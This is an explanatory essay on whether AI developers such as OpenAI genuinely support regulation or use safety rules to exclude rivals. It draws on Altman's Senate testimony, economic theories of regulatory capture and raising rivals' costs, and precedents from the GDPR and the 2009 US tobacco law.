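# Do AI companies want to be regulated? Resistance to safety rules and the charge that incumbents use them to shut out rivals

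## What are AI companies accused of, and how do the accusations differ?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They have said many times that governments should regulate them. Some critics think the companies support regulation only until a government proposes an actual rule. Others think the companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out.

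Both camps can quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy invited him to propose rules. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before anyone could deploy it, and outside experts would audit the results. He wanted lighter treatment for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects, and told another senator that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google". He wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023.

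Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified before a different Senate committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would harm the United States in its race with China. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Asked whether the industry could regulate itself, he said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of it going too far. He wanted one light-touch federal framework instead of fifty state ones. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST, the federal standards institute, needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman thought it unnecessary, though possibly helpful.

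It seems fair to call Altman's change a reversal, because he had proposed an agency that would test models and could refuse licences, which is a form of prior approval. But Cruz's wording partly explains the change. Few witnesses would endorse a process that the chairman had already labelled heavy-handed, and the European Union's AI Act does not in fact require developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

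It is harder to say why Altman changed his position. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) points out that a different party held power by then, and the official notice, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), had framed the session around removing regulatory barriers. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman himself said he had "learned more about how the world works". He had already raised the worry about China in 2023, when he listed it among the dangers of a new agency.

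### Two accusations

The first accusation, called here the double-standard critique, is that AI developers support regulation in principle but resist the rules that would constrain them. On this view, general support makes a company look responsible but commits it to nothing until a legislature specifies a duty, a deadline and a penalty. If the critique is right, companies will oppose binding rules, and their opposition will grow as a rule becomes more specific and more likely to pass.

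The ladder critique is that incumbents, the firms already established in a market, favour regulation because it stops others from rising as they did. If this is right, incumbents should actively lobby for binding rules, because a rule can exclude rivals only if it passes. Altman's licensing proposal drew this charge at once. The free-market website Econlib translated it as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry" and argued that OpenAI could use government to thin out its competitors and avoid the expense of out-innovating them. The economist Joshua Gans called a licence about as classic a restriction on entry as one could get, and said antitrust law would not apply because the government itself would provide the restriction.

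If a company fights a binding rule that would cover it, that is evidence for the charge of a double standard and, on its face, against the charge that it uses regulation to shut out rivals. If it campaigns for such a rule, the reverse is true.

Neither critique explains very well why Altman reversed his position on licences between his 2023 and 2025 appearances. If OpenAI wanted licences in 2023 to shut out competitors, it had at least as many to shut out in 2025. The double-standard critique explains the reversal better, but it implies that companies will praise regulation when doing so carries no risk, and Altman could have safely praised licences in May 2025. No licensing bill was close to passing, and Senator Brian Schatz told him that he didn't think anybody on the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval. It would be simpler to suppose that Altman fitted his testimony to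 each audience, or that he sincerely changed his mind, but two hearings are not enough evidence to tell which.

Both critiques can also be true of one company, because rules differ in whom they burden most. A large developer might back a licence that costs it little but costs a start-up a great deal, and in the same year fight a liability law that exposes its business, with hundreds of millions of users, to lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, had lobbied the EU to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, even as its chief executive was recommending licences in Washington. Such a company wants rules that improve its position relative to everyone else's, so it will appear to support regulation at some times and oppose it at others.

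The combined accusation, that AI companies support rules that burden their rivals and oppose rules that burden themselves, is plausible but too easy to make. If critics treat support for a rule as proof that a company wants to shut out rivals, and opposition as proof of a double standard, nothing the company does can count in its favour. The accusation can be tested only if critics say beforehand whom a given rule would burden. A company that backs a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or opposes one that falls mainly on rivals, would then be evidence against the accusation.

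At face value, Altman's exemption for small developers counts against the ladder critique, since a firm trying to exclude rivals would want the burden to fall on all of them, but its effect depends on the rival. He suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that the law could require a licence only above a certain threshold. Computing power would be the easiest measure, he said, though he would prefer a test of capabilities, such as whether a model can help create novel biological agents. A well-funded challenger would reach such a threshold just as it began to compete with OpenAI, while a two-person start-up would never reach it. According to Gans, the successful start-up could then go through the licensing process or sell itself to a firm that already holds a licence, probably at a price that suits the buyer. He compared the result to biotechnology, where small companies develop drugs and large pharmaceutical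 companies end up in the stronger position. The exemption therefore protects firms that stay small, but whether it also protects those that try to grow depends on how hard the licence is to get, and in 2023 nobody had written one.

### From British tariffs to AI licences

The ladder image comes from Friedrich List's *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), a German economist's attack on British free-trade doctrine, and it described nations rather than companies. List held that free competition benefits two nations only when their industrial development is nearly equal, so a nation that has fallen behind must first build up its own strength. List argued that Britain had built its manufacturing behind protective duties and restrictions on foreign shipping, then recommended free trade to other countries once nobody could compete with it. He compared this to a man who reaches the top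 and "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". One of his examples was a French minister, Villèle, who declined a British invitation to open the French market. Villèle reportedly replied that free trade suited a country as advanced as Britain, and that France would adopt it when French industry was ready.

In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) revived the image for the age of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. He argued that almost all of today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to develop, Britain and the United States most aggressively, and that they now press poorer countries not to use them. He extended the argument from trade to institutions. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, for example, yet rich countries expect strong patent protection from countries at a much earlier stage of development.

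By 2023 people were using the phrase about AI. A Substack essay, *OpenAI Rushed Up the Ladder It Is Now Kicking Away*, opens with List's sentence and has the subtitle "Got no moat? Just build one". A moat is whatever protects a business from competitors.

The accusation against firms differs a good deal from the one against nations, starting with the direction of the policy. In List's account, Britain kicked away the ladder by preaching less government interference, whereas critics accuse OpenAI of doing it by asking for more. Chang's point about patents is a closer parallel, because it also involves a party at the top demanding a standard that it never had to meet on the way up, as OpenAI trained and released GPT-4 without a licence.

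A firm also has to follow the rule it asks for. Britain gave up little by recommending free trade to Germany, but OpenAI would have needed a licence for its own next model, and AI companies replace their best models every few months. A rule can therefore shut out rivals only if it burdens them more than the incumbent, and whether it does is an economic question that has to be answered case by case. A firm can't impose a rule by itself either. It has to persuade legislators, who have their own reasons to support or oppose one.

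The charge also has less moral force when applied to AI. List and Chang were defending the prospects of whole populations. When a rule shuts out an AI start-up, the public loses some competition, perhaps a lot of it, but nobody has a claim to succeed in the AI business comparable to a country's claim to develop. The IEA's *Ha Joon Chang*, a hostile reply from a British free-market think tank, summarises his complaint as "do as I say, not as I did". Such hypocrisy is unattractive, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad, just as crash tests are a good idea even though the first carmakers sold cars without them.

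Since 1841, the weakness of the image has been that using it means inferring a motive from a position. List thought free trade was wrong for Germany, but he also presented the doctrine as a clever device. Historians of economics have objected to how he did this. *Friedrich List's Adam Smith Historiography and the Contested Origins of Development Theory* (2012) accuses him of deliberately caricaturing Smith to have something to argue against. Anyone who concludes from Altman's support for licences that he wanted to hobble competitors is making the same kind of inference. It may be right, but his position alone can't establish it, since people with nothing to sell also supported licences. For example, Gary Marcus, the New York University scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023 and openly distrusted the big companies, wanted a process like the one for approving new drugs.

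### Captured rules, weak rules and missing rules

Altman warned the senators against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus agreed, and also warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act, nothing really happens, and "we just keep out the little players".

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe regulatory capture in general-purpose AI as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. They add that industry participation is an important part of making policy, so a meeting between a company and a senator is not in itself capture. The 17 experts they interviewed worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. They were less concerned about small firms being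 shut out, which is the main charge in the ladder critique.

A captured rule can therefore be strict or lax. A demanding licence that only three companies can obtain may be captured, and so may a disclosure law that requires companies to publish only what they already publish. But a weak rule, or the absence of one, isn't necessarily the result of capture. Legislators also weaken or abandon bills because they lack the votes, don't know enough about the technology to specify anything tougher, or think the costs are too high. A law's weakness is a reason to investigate, but to show capture, a critic needs evidence that industry pressure changed the outcome and that the public would have been better off without the change.

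A lack of expertise in government can produce something like capture even when nobody acts in bad faith. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that incumbents often write the rules that govern them, because anxious lawmakers who don't understand the technology turn to the firms that do. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, made a similar point about enforcement. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em".

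### The parties and the laws

The term "AI companies" covers firms with different interests, and even the large ones disagree. At the 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which would have shifted some of the burden from companies that train AI systems to those that deploy them. Most smaller developers fall below the thresholds in recent laws, but some hope to grow past them, and they would have smaller legal departments to help them comply. Investors' interests differ too. A venture capital firm with a portfolio of start-ups has an incentive to repeat the charge that incumbents use regulation to shut out rivals, while a backer of a frontier developer may welcome a market with few entrants.

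Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have a more specific complaint. A developer can't recall such a model after release or supervise what people do with it, so a rule that assumes continuing control may amount to a ban. FEE, a free-market foundation, argues on their behalf that AI laws make the technology more exclusive without making it safer. FEE, Econlib and R Street would be sceptical of most regulation whoever proposed it. Their account of incumbents' motives may still be correct, but it also supports their case against regulation.

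Safety groups, which want binding rules because they fear serious or catastrophic harm from AI, tend to make the double-standard critique. The ladder critique is awkward for them because opponents use it against the laws they support. Legislators have used both arguments. Blumenthal, who favoured regulation, warned in 2023 that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". Cruz complained in 2025 that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported rules he considered harmful.

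Most of the evidence about what the companies want comes from five pieces of legislation, which are easy to confuse. Senator Cruz, for example, told the 2025 hearing that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", when the state legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. The two newest laws, in New York and Illinois, take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the New York requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

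| Law | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sets duties according to risk, with separate duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; the European Commission has had powers to enforce the general-purpose duties since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Would have required safety measures before release and exposed developers of very large models to lawsuits | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
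| California SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Became law in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

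## How can a safety rule benefit the companies it binds?

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its competitors more or keeps them out of the market. Economists have studied this since the early 1970s, mostly in relation to oil, trucking and pollution. Critics who accuse AI companies of using safety rules to shut out rivals rely on that work, whether or not they cite it.

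The best-known text is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler treated regulation as something industries obtain from politicians in exchange for votes and money. "As a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", he wrote, and he argued that it works mainly to the industry's benefit. The state has a power to coerce people that companies lack, and an industry may want it to use that power in four ways: to pay subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

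Stigler thought an industry would usually rather be protected from newcomers than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his account, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. He therefore proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. It can often succeed because each member of the public loses too little to bother learning about the policy, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

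Taken literally, Stigler's claim is too strong. An anniversary essay on the economics site ProMarket says he "overclaims", and his own evidence was thin. He tested whether American states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger or more concentrated in big cities, and conceded that the results were "not robust". According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, points out that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, which cope better with its administrative costs. So an AI law that shuts out competitors could still make people safer.

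Stigler mostly wrote about whole industries, whereas the ladder critique is about some firms in an industry gaining at the expense of others. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how this could happen in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive its rivals out. This is expensive, because the firm that sells the most also loses the most, and it pays off only if the rivals leave. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the large firm can then raise its price or take more of the market. Boycotts, advertising races and government regulation can all have this effect. They wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

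In their model one dominant firm competes with many small ones. The dominant firm gains if a rule raises the price it can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much of the small firms' extra cost reaches the customer, and their equations imply the following:

Price rise = (rise in the small firms' marginal cost) ÷ [1 + a ÷ (b × (1 − m))]

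Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The letter *a* measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when prices rise, *b* measures how sharply the small firms cut production when it becomes less profitable, and *m* is the dominant firm's share of the market. If *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *m* is one half, the price rises by half of the small firms' extra cost. The dominant firm then profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than half as much as theirs. If customers can easily do without the product, or switch to something the rule doesn't cover, *a* is large and the gain almost disappears. An AI company whose customers could move to an unregulated model would gain little from such a rule.

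The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, circulated Salop and Scheffman's paper in January 1983. A few months later Bruce Yandle, the commission's executive director, published *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an essay on why companies' support for regulation often goes unnoticed. In it he recalls joining a government council in 1976 to review proposed rules, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared these companies to bootleggers who favoured laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied openly for those laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to shut.

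In AI policy, safety groups would be the Baptists and frontier developers the bootleggers. The comparison is unflattering to the companies, but it doesn't imply that the safety groups are wrong about the risks. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), noted that bootleggers would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they would lose their customers. A company that wants to exclude rivals should likewise care less about whether AI is regulated than about which version of a rule passes, so that is where to look for its influence.

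### A rule and one possible entrant

A small model shows when exclusion pays. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose one incumbent sells an AI model and one start-up is thinking of competing with it. The start-up expects a profit of $15 million (E). Its entry would cost the incumbent $100 million (D), because the incumbent would have to cut prices for all its existing customers. A legislature then considers a safety rule that would cost each firm $20 million (F) for testing, paperwork and lawyers, whatever the firm's size.

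Under the rule, the start-up would lose $5 million by entering, so it stays out. The incumbent pays $20 million and avoids a loss of $100 million, which leaves it $80 million better off than without the rule.

A safety rule can benefit an incumbent by keeping a rival out of the market, but only if complying costs more than the rival would earn by entering and less than the incumbent would lose to the new competition. For example, a start-up might expect to earn $15 million by entering a market, while the incumbent would lose $100 million. If the rule cost each company $10 million, the start-up would still enter and make $5 million, and the incumbent would bear both the cost of the rule and the new competition. If the rule cost each company $120 million, it would keep the start-up out, but the incumbent would have spent $120 million to save $100 million.

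The incumbent also pays the $20 million for certain to prevent a loss that may never happen, so if the start-up's chance of entering the market is below one in five, the incumbent would do better without the rule. And the rule excludes only firms for which $20 million is a significant expense. If the incumbent is worried about another giant, such as Google, both will pay and stay in the market. The ladder critique is therefore more plausible where the threat comes from small firms than where a few very large ones mainly compete with each other.

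In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (2015), Hviid and Olczak show formally that raising every firm's fixed costs can benefit one of them, even if its own costs rise by as much as its rivals' or more. This is usually not true of costs that vary with output. They note that the cost of complying with regulation typically doesn't depend on how much a firm produces, so it is the kind of cost that can exclude rivals. Vipra and Korinek apply the same reasoning to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), arguing that established companies would find it easier to comply with safety standards and limits on computing power, whatever the intentions of those who propose them.

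The formal version also suggests that the invented numbers above make the strategy look easier than it is. In the textbook case, two identical firms each decide how much to produce, and demand falls steadily as the price rises. If a monopolist would earn $144 million, two competitors would earn $64 million each. E is then $64 million and D is $144 million minus $64 million, or $80 million, so under the simple condition a rule would have to cost between $64 million and $80 million to be worth having. The range is narrow because a competitor as good as the incumbent has a lot to gain by entering, so only an expensive rule would deter it. Exclusion is much easier when the entrant would earn little but would force prices down for everyone.

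Hviid and Olczak think a cheaper rule can sometimes be enough to keep rivals out. If a firm chooses to take on a cost, its rivals may conclude that it plans to stay and produce as much as a monopolist would. In the textbook case, a competitor would earn only $36 million against that much output, so a rule costing slightly more would keep it out. But they find that a market leader, which commits to its output before its rivals do, has less to gain. It would already earn $72 million despite competition, so it would pay no more than another $72 million to become a monopolist. It is hard to know whether legislators, start-ups or AI companies reason this way, but the model shows that being the leader is not by itself a reason to want costly regulation.

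### What an excluding incumbent should want

The model becomes more useful when the rule changes. Suppose that the legislature exempts small firms. The start-up enters as it would have done anyway, and the incumbent loses $20 million with nothing to show for it. A company that wants exclusion should therefore oppose exemptions for entrants, or at least ask for a low threshold. (Where AI laws have actually put their thresholds is an empirical question.)

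What the company asked for matters here because the final law may not reflect it. Stigler noticed that politicians tend to favour small firms even in schemes that an industry has sought. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Similarly, a large developer could have lobbied for an AI law but failed to keep out an exemption for small firms.

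A charge that grows with sales also fails to keep rivals out. If the rule costs 1 per cent of revenue, an incumbent with sales of $4 billion pays $40 million. A start-up with sales of $200 million pays $2 million, still expects a profit of $13 million, and enters. This may help explain why firms tend to oppose pollution taxes, under which they pay for every unit they still emit. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, describe private industry's opposition as almost unanimous. They expect firms to prefer fixed standards, or tradeable permits that the government gives free to existing polluters. But a firm would dislike a pollution tax even if it didn't want to exclude rivals, because it would have to pay the tax as well as the cost of cutting its emissions.

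Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, falls even more heavily on the rich. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that nobody can pay more than they own. To someone with $30,000, being liable for $100,000 is no worse than being liable for $30,000. Suppose that each firm's AI model has a one in a hundred chance of causing $5 billion of harm. An incumbent able to pay all of it faces an expected bill of $50 million. A start-up with assets of $50 million can lose no more than that, so its expected bill is only $500,000 and it will still enter the market. An incumbent that wants to keep rivals out should therefore oppose liability laws.

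Shavell's main concern was safety. A firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. It may not buy insurance either, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. A legislature might respond by making insurance compulsory. In the example, an insurer would have to charge each firm about $50 million, which is more than the start-up expects to earn and less than the incumbent would lose to competition, so the incumbent should support the law it would otherwise have fought. Some costs of a lawsuit, such as expert advice and executives' time, also don't shrink with the size of the defendant, so even ordinary liability can hurt a small firm more than the simple calculation suggests.

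Delays before release are harder to assess. Suppose the incumbent's new model would earn $2 million a day while it is the best on the market. A 90-day review would cost the incumbent $180 million, more than it could gain by keeping the start-up out. A follower with a less advanced model would lose less, and if the rule applied only to the most capable models, it could use the time to catch up. But the incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the review, whereas a start-up with one product and enough money for a year might not survive the wait. The usual prediction that a leader should fight delays to its own releases is weaker than the one about exemptions.

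The clearest way to exclude a rival is to require a licence that the government can refuse, since a refusal keeps a firm out however profitable it expects to be. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline start a major route network since the board's creation in 1938. A licence also carries risks for the incumbent, because the agency could reject its next model or admit outsiders for political reasons. An incumbent would do best with a licence that it is confident of getting and that covers the company instead of each new model.

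Mandatory standards are a cheaper way to get the same result. If the incumbent already runs the required tests, the rule might cost it $1 million and the start-up $20 million, and the incumbent would gain $99 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) says that dominant technology companies often propose their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or differently designed systems will struggle to follow them. Dickinson may be right, but a company that sincerely believed in its own safety tests would also propose them. Its response to a bill that allows other methods of reaching the same level of safety could help show which motive it has. Yandle made a similar distinction in 1999, when he expected bootleggers to favour rules that prescribe a particular technology over rules that set a goal and let firms find the cheapest way to meet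 it.

Yandle also treated tougher requirements for newcomers as a sign that bootleggers were involved. American pollution law has often set stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones, which protects companies that already own plants. The equivalent for AI would be an exemption for models already on the market, but it would soon lose most of its value because developers replace their best models so quickly. Keohane and colleagues argue that, in general, firms with no plans to expand benefit most from such barriers.

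| Type of rule | Who bears most of the cost | What an incumbent seeking exclusion should do |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that the government can refuse | Firms without one | Support it, if confident of getting one |
| The same fixed cost for every developer | Small firms, relative to their profits | Support it, if E < F < D |
| A standard that the incumbent already meets | Competitors that work differently | Support it |
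| Duties with an exemption for entrants | Incumbents | Oppose the exemption, and the rule if the exemption stays |
| A charge that grows with sales | Large firms | Oppose it |
| Liability without compulsory insurance | Firms with large assets | Oppose it |
| A delay before release | Often the leader, but sometimes a start-up short of money | Usually oppose it |

These predictions come from theory and apply to a company that cares only about excluding rivals. Keohane and colleagues thought the theoretical arguments were strong but found no conclusive evidence that firms lobby this way. The record of other regulated industries is mixed.

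### Other reasons to back a rule

A company can profit from a safety rule even if the rule shuts out no competitors. Hospitals and banks may hesitate to buy an AI product whose safety they can't judge, and an accident at one developer could put customers off all of them. A credible rule might bring in enough new business to cover its cost. Salop and Scheffman allow that when a measure increases demand, buyers may also end up better off, even at a higher price. A company with this motive should want a rule that the public trusts, which probably means real enforcement. It should not object to small competitors as long as they don't cause accidents.

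Another motive is to have one rule instead of many. If each of the fifty states passed its own AI law and each cost $2 million to obey, a developer would pay $100 million. It would gladly accept a single federal law costing $20 million, even if it had no competitors. Yandle noted that uniform federal rules suit industries with national markets, and that environmental groups like them too, because lobbying Congress is easier than lobbying fifty state capitols. A company shows this motive when it supports a federal law only if that law pre-empts, or overrides, the state ones. It might also hope that the federal law will be weaker, which its support for uniformity alone wouldn't reveal.

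Rules can also protect a company from lawsuits. Under negligence law, a firm owes nothing for an accident if it took proper care, as Shavell's model assumes, but it may not know beforehand what a court will count as proper care. If a statute lists the required precautions and courts accept compliance as a defence, the company can spend, say, $20 million on following it and avoid an expected $50 million in damages. Yandle thought polluters had made a similar exchange when federal statutes replaced the common law, which judges build up case by case. Under the common law, unpredictable judges had sometimes shut polluters down. Dickinson, who is sceptical of most new AI laws, would leave much of the field to the common law, partly because he fears capture. This gives him something in common with safety advocates who want AI companies to be liable for harm, although they would disagree about most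 other things.

The last motive is to slow a race that no company can leave on its own without falling behind. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may push developers to release models quickly and spend less on safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers must each decide whether to spend three months testing a new model. If both test, each earns $60 million. If neither does, accidents reduce each one's profit to $50 million. If only one tests, it earns $30 million while the other gets ahead and earns $80 million. Each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other decides, so both skip them and earn $50 million. A law requiring both to test would leave each $10 million better off. They could try to make a private agreement to test, but competition law may prevent it, and either might break the agreement.

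A developer in that position would sincerely want to be regulated and would also profit from it. It might have resisted the same precautions when nobody else had to take them, which would look like a double standard. Its support would depend on the rule covering every competitor that could overtake it, and so would the support of an incumbent trying to shut out rivals. But a company that only wants to slow the race has no reason to burden firms too small to be in it, whereas one that wants to prevent future competition does, at least if it expects some of them to grow.

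## What happened when large firms in other industries backed regulation?

People who accuse AI companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals often point to older industries, which fit the accusation to varying degrees. Tobacco and airlines fit best, because large companies asked for the law. Europe's data protection law seems to have helped technology companies that had lobbied to soften it, and the big American credit-rating agencies owe their protected position to a rule about stockbrokers' finances.

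### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data about people in the European Union. The EU adopted it in April 2016. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, or €20 million if that is more.

Facebook, for one, had tried to soften the EU's data protection law. Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law* describes a 2013 internal memo in which its executives recorded asking Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, to be "even more active and vocal" about his concerns. They told the Irish prime minister that the draft threatened jobs and growth. Viviane Reding, the European commissioner in charge, complained that Facebook's lobbying focused only on its disagreements. "Even when we would say, we are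 for it, she couldn't really hear," the memo's author wrote. That looks very much like the double standard, although a company can honestly support a law's aims and dislike its details.

Companies other than Facebook also lobbied over the GDPR. According to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*, the campaigner Max Schrems found that members of the European Parliament had copied amendments word for word from corporate lobbying papers. Jančiūtė (2018), in a doctoral thesis on how the EU made the law, says that commercial and political interests lobbied against it to an unprecedented extent. But Atikcan and Chalmers (2019), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, found that while finance and retail firms had particular reasons to oppose the GDPR, a larger, mixed group of firms with more lobbying power supported it.

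Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how the law affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. A browser contacts these vendors when it opens a web page, so an outsider can use software to see which ones a site uses. The economists scanned more than 27,000 popular sites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be browsing from France.

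A week after enforcement began, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors, and sites tended to keep the big ones. The usual index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. (A monopoly would score 10,000.)

| Type of vendor | Change in concentration after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks | Leading vendor, and how often sites kept it when they dropped either it or a competitor in the first week |
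|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% | Google, 98.9% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% | Google, 74.3% |
| Visitor statistics | +5.8% | −0.2% | Google, 93.5% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% | Facebook, 87.2% |
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% | |

By the end of 2018 the effect had mostly disappeared, except in advertising. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have concluded that they could safely return to their old habits. But vendor use had also been growing for years, and the GDPR reached so far beyond Europe that Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group. They therefore relied most on the one-week figures. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which is hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR. They measured how many sites used each vendor but had no data on prices.

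The large vendors gained because customers chose them, whereas in the exclusion model an incumbent gains because compliance would cost a rival more than the rival would earn, so it stays out. A website that shared data with a careless vendor could itself break the law, so a well-known vendor may have seemed safer, or it may have had the better product.

The GDPR may also have kept newcomers out, which is closer to what the ladder critique predicts. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new ones fell by 47 per cent. Apps that would have succeeded were lost nearly as often as apps that would have failed, because developers can't tell beforehand which app will catch on. Of the 650 German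 developers who answered the paper's survey, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In 2018 it was removing outdated apps for the first time in its store's ten-year history, and 116,654 apps disappeared on one day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and there was no comparable drop in its store.

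This objection badly weakens the figure for exits. It weakens the figure for launches less, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by half on Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. But launches had started to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers anticipated it, though a worldwide slowdown in app-making would produce much the same pattern. Fewer launches also don't by themselves show that large developers gained.

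*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, a report by the campaign group LobbyControl, describes Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbying the European Commission to loosen the GDPR. If the law had given the largest technology companies a lasting advantage over their rivals, they would probably defend it. A law can evidently favour incumbents for a while even if they didn't want it, so evidence that large AI developers gained from a rule would not show that they had sought it for that gain.

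### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, asked for regulation. In the 1990s it had joined other tobacco companies in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. In February 2000, a few weeks before the Supreme Court ruled in the industry's favour, it announced that it was open to some regulation.

Philip Morris had conditions for its support, which Barker (2009) describes in *Thank You for Regulating*, a critical account written shortly before the law passed. One was protection from damages claims under state law. When a draft bill in 2000 left this out, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company also helped to write legislation. It publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that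 it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

Redhead and Burrows (2007), in *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, a report for Congress, described the bill that eventually emerged as the product of months of negotiation over the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. Both sides supported it. The version that Congress enacted in 2009 gave the FDA power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes, but the agency could not ban them, remove all their nicotine or raise the minimum age for buying them above 18. The law banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article in a medical journal that year, objected that the law stopped states from setting their own product standards. It also warned that the FDA would have to consider so many things before acting, including the risk of creating a black market, that the industry could delay any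 rule in court for years.

Philip Morris's competitors thought the law would keep market shares as they were. While Congress debated it, Philip Morris had about 51 per cent of US cigarette sales and Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, had about 28 per cent, according to Investor's Business Daily. A spokesman for Reynolds's tobacco company called the bill "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. CSP Daily News reported that a competitor expected to lose its ability to communicate with smokers while the law locked in the leader's share. This complaint is plausible, because advertising restrictions do little harm to a company that already sells half of all cigarettes but take away a smaller company's best means of attracting the leader's customers. The law also let products that were on sale in February 2007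 stay on the market and made new ones wait for the FDA's permission. Yandle regarded that kind of favour to existing products as a sign of bootleggers at work.

The company said the law would remove uncertainty, and a lawyer for its parent, Altria, expected that supporting the bill would strengthen the company's reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker. These motives are also self-interested, but they don't depend on shutting out rivals.

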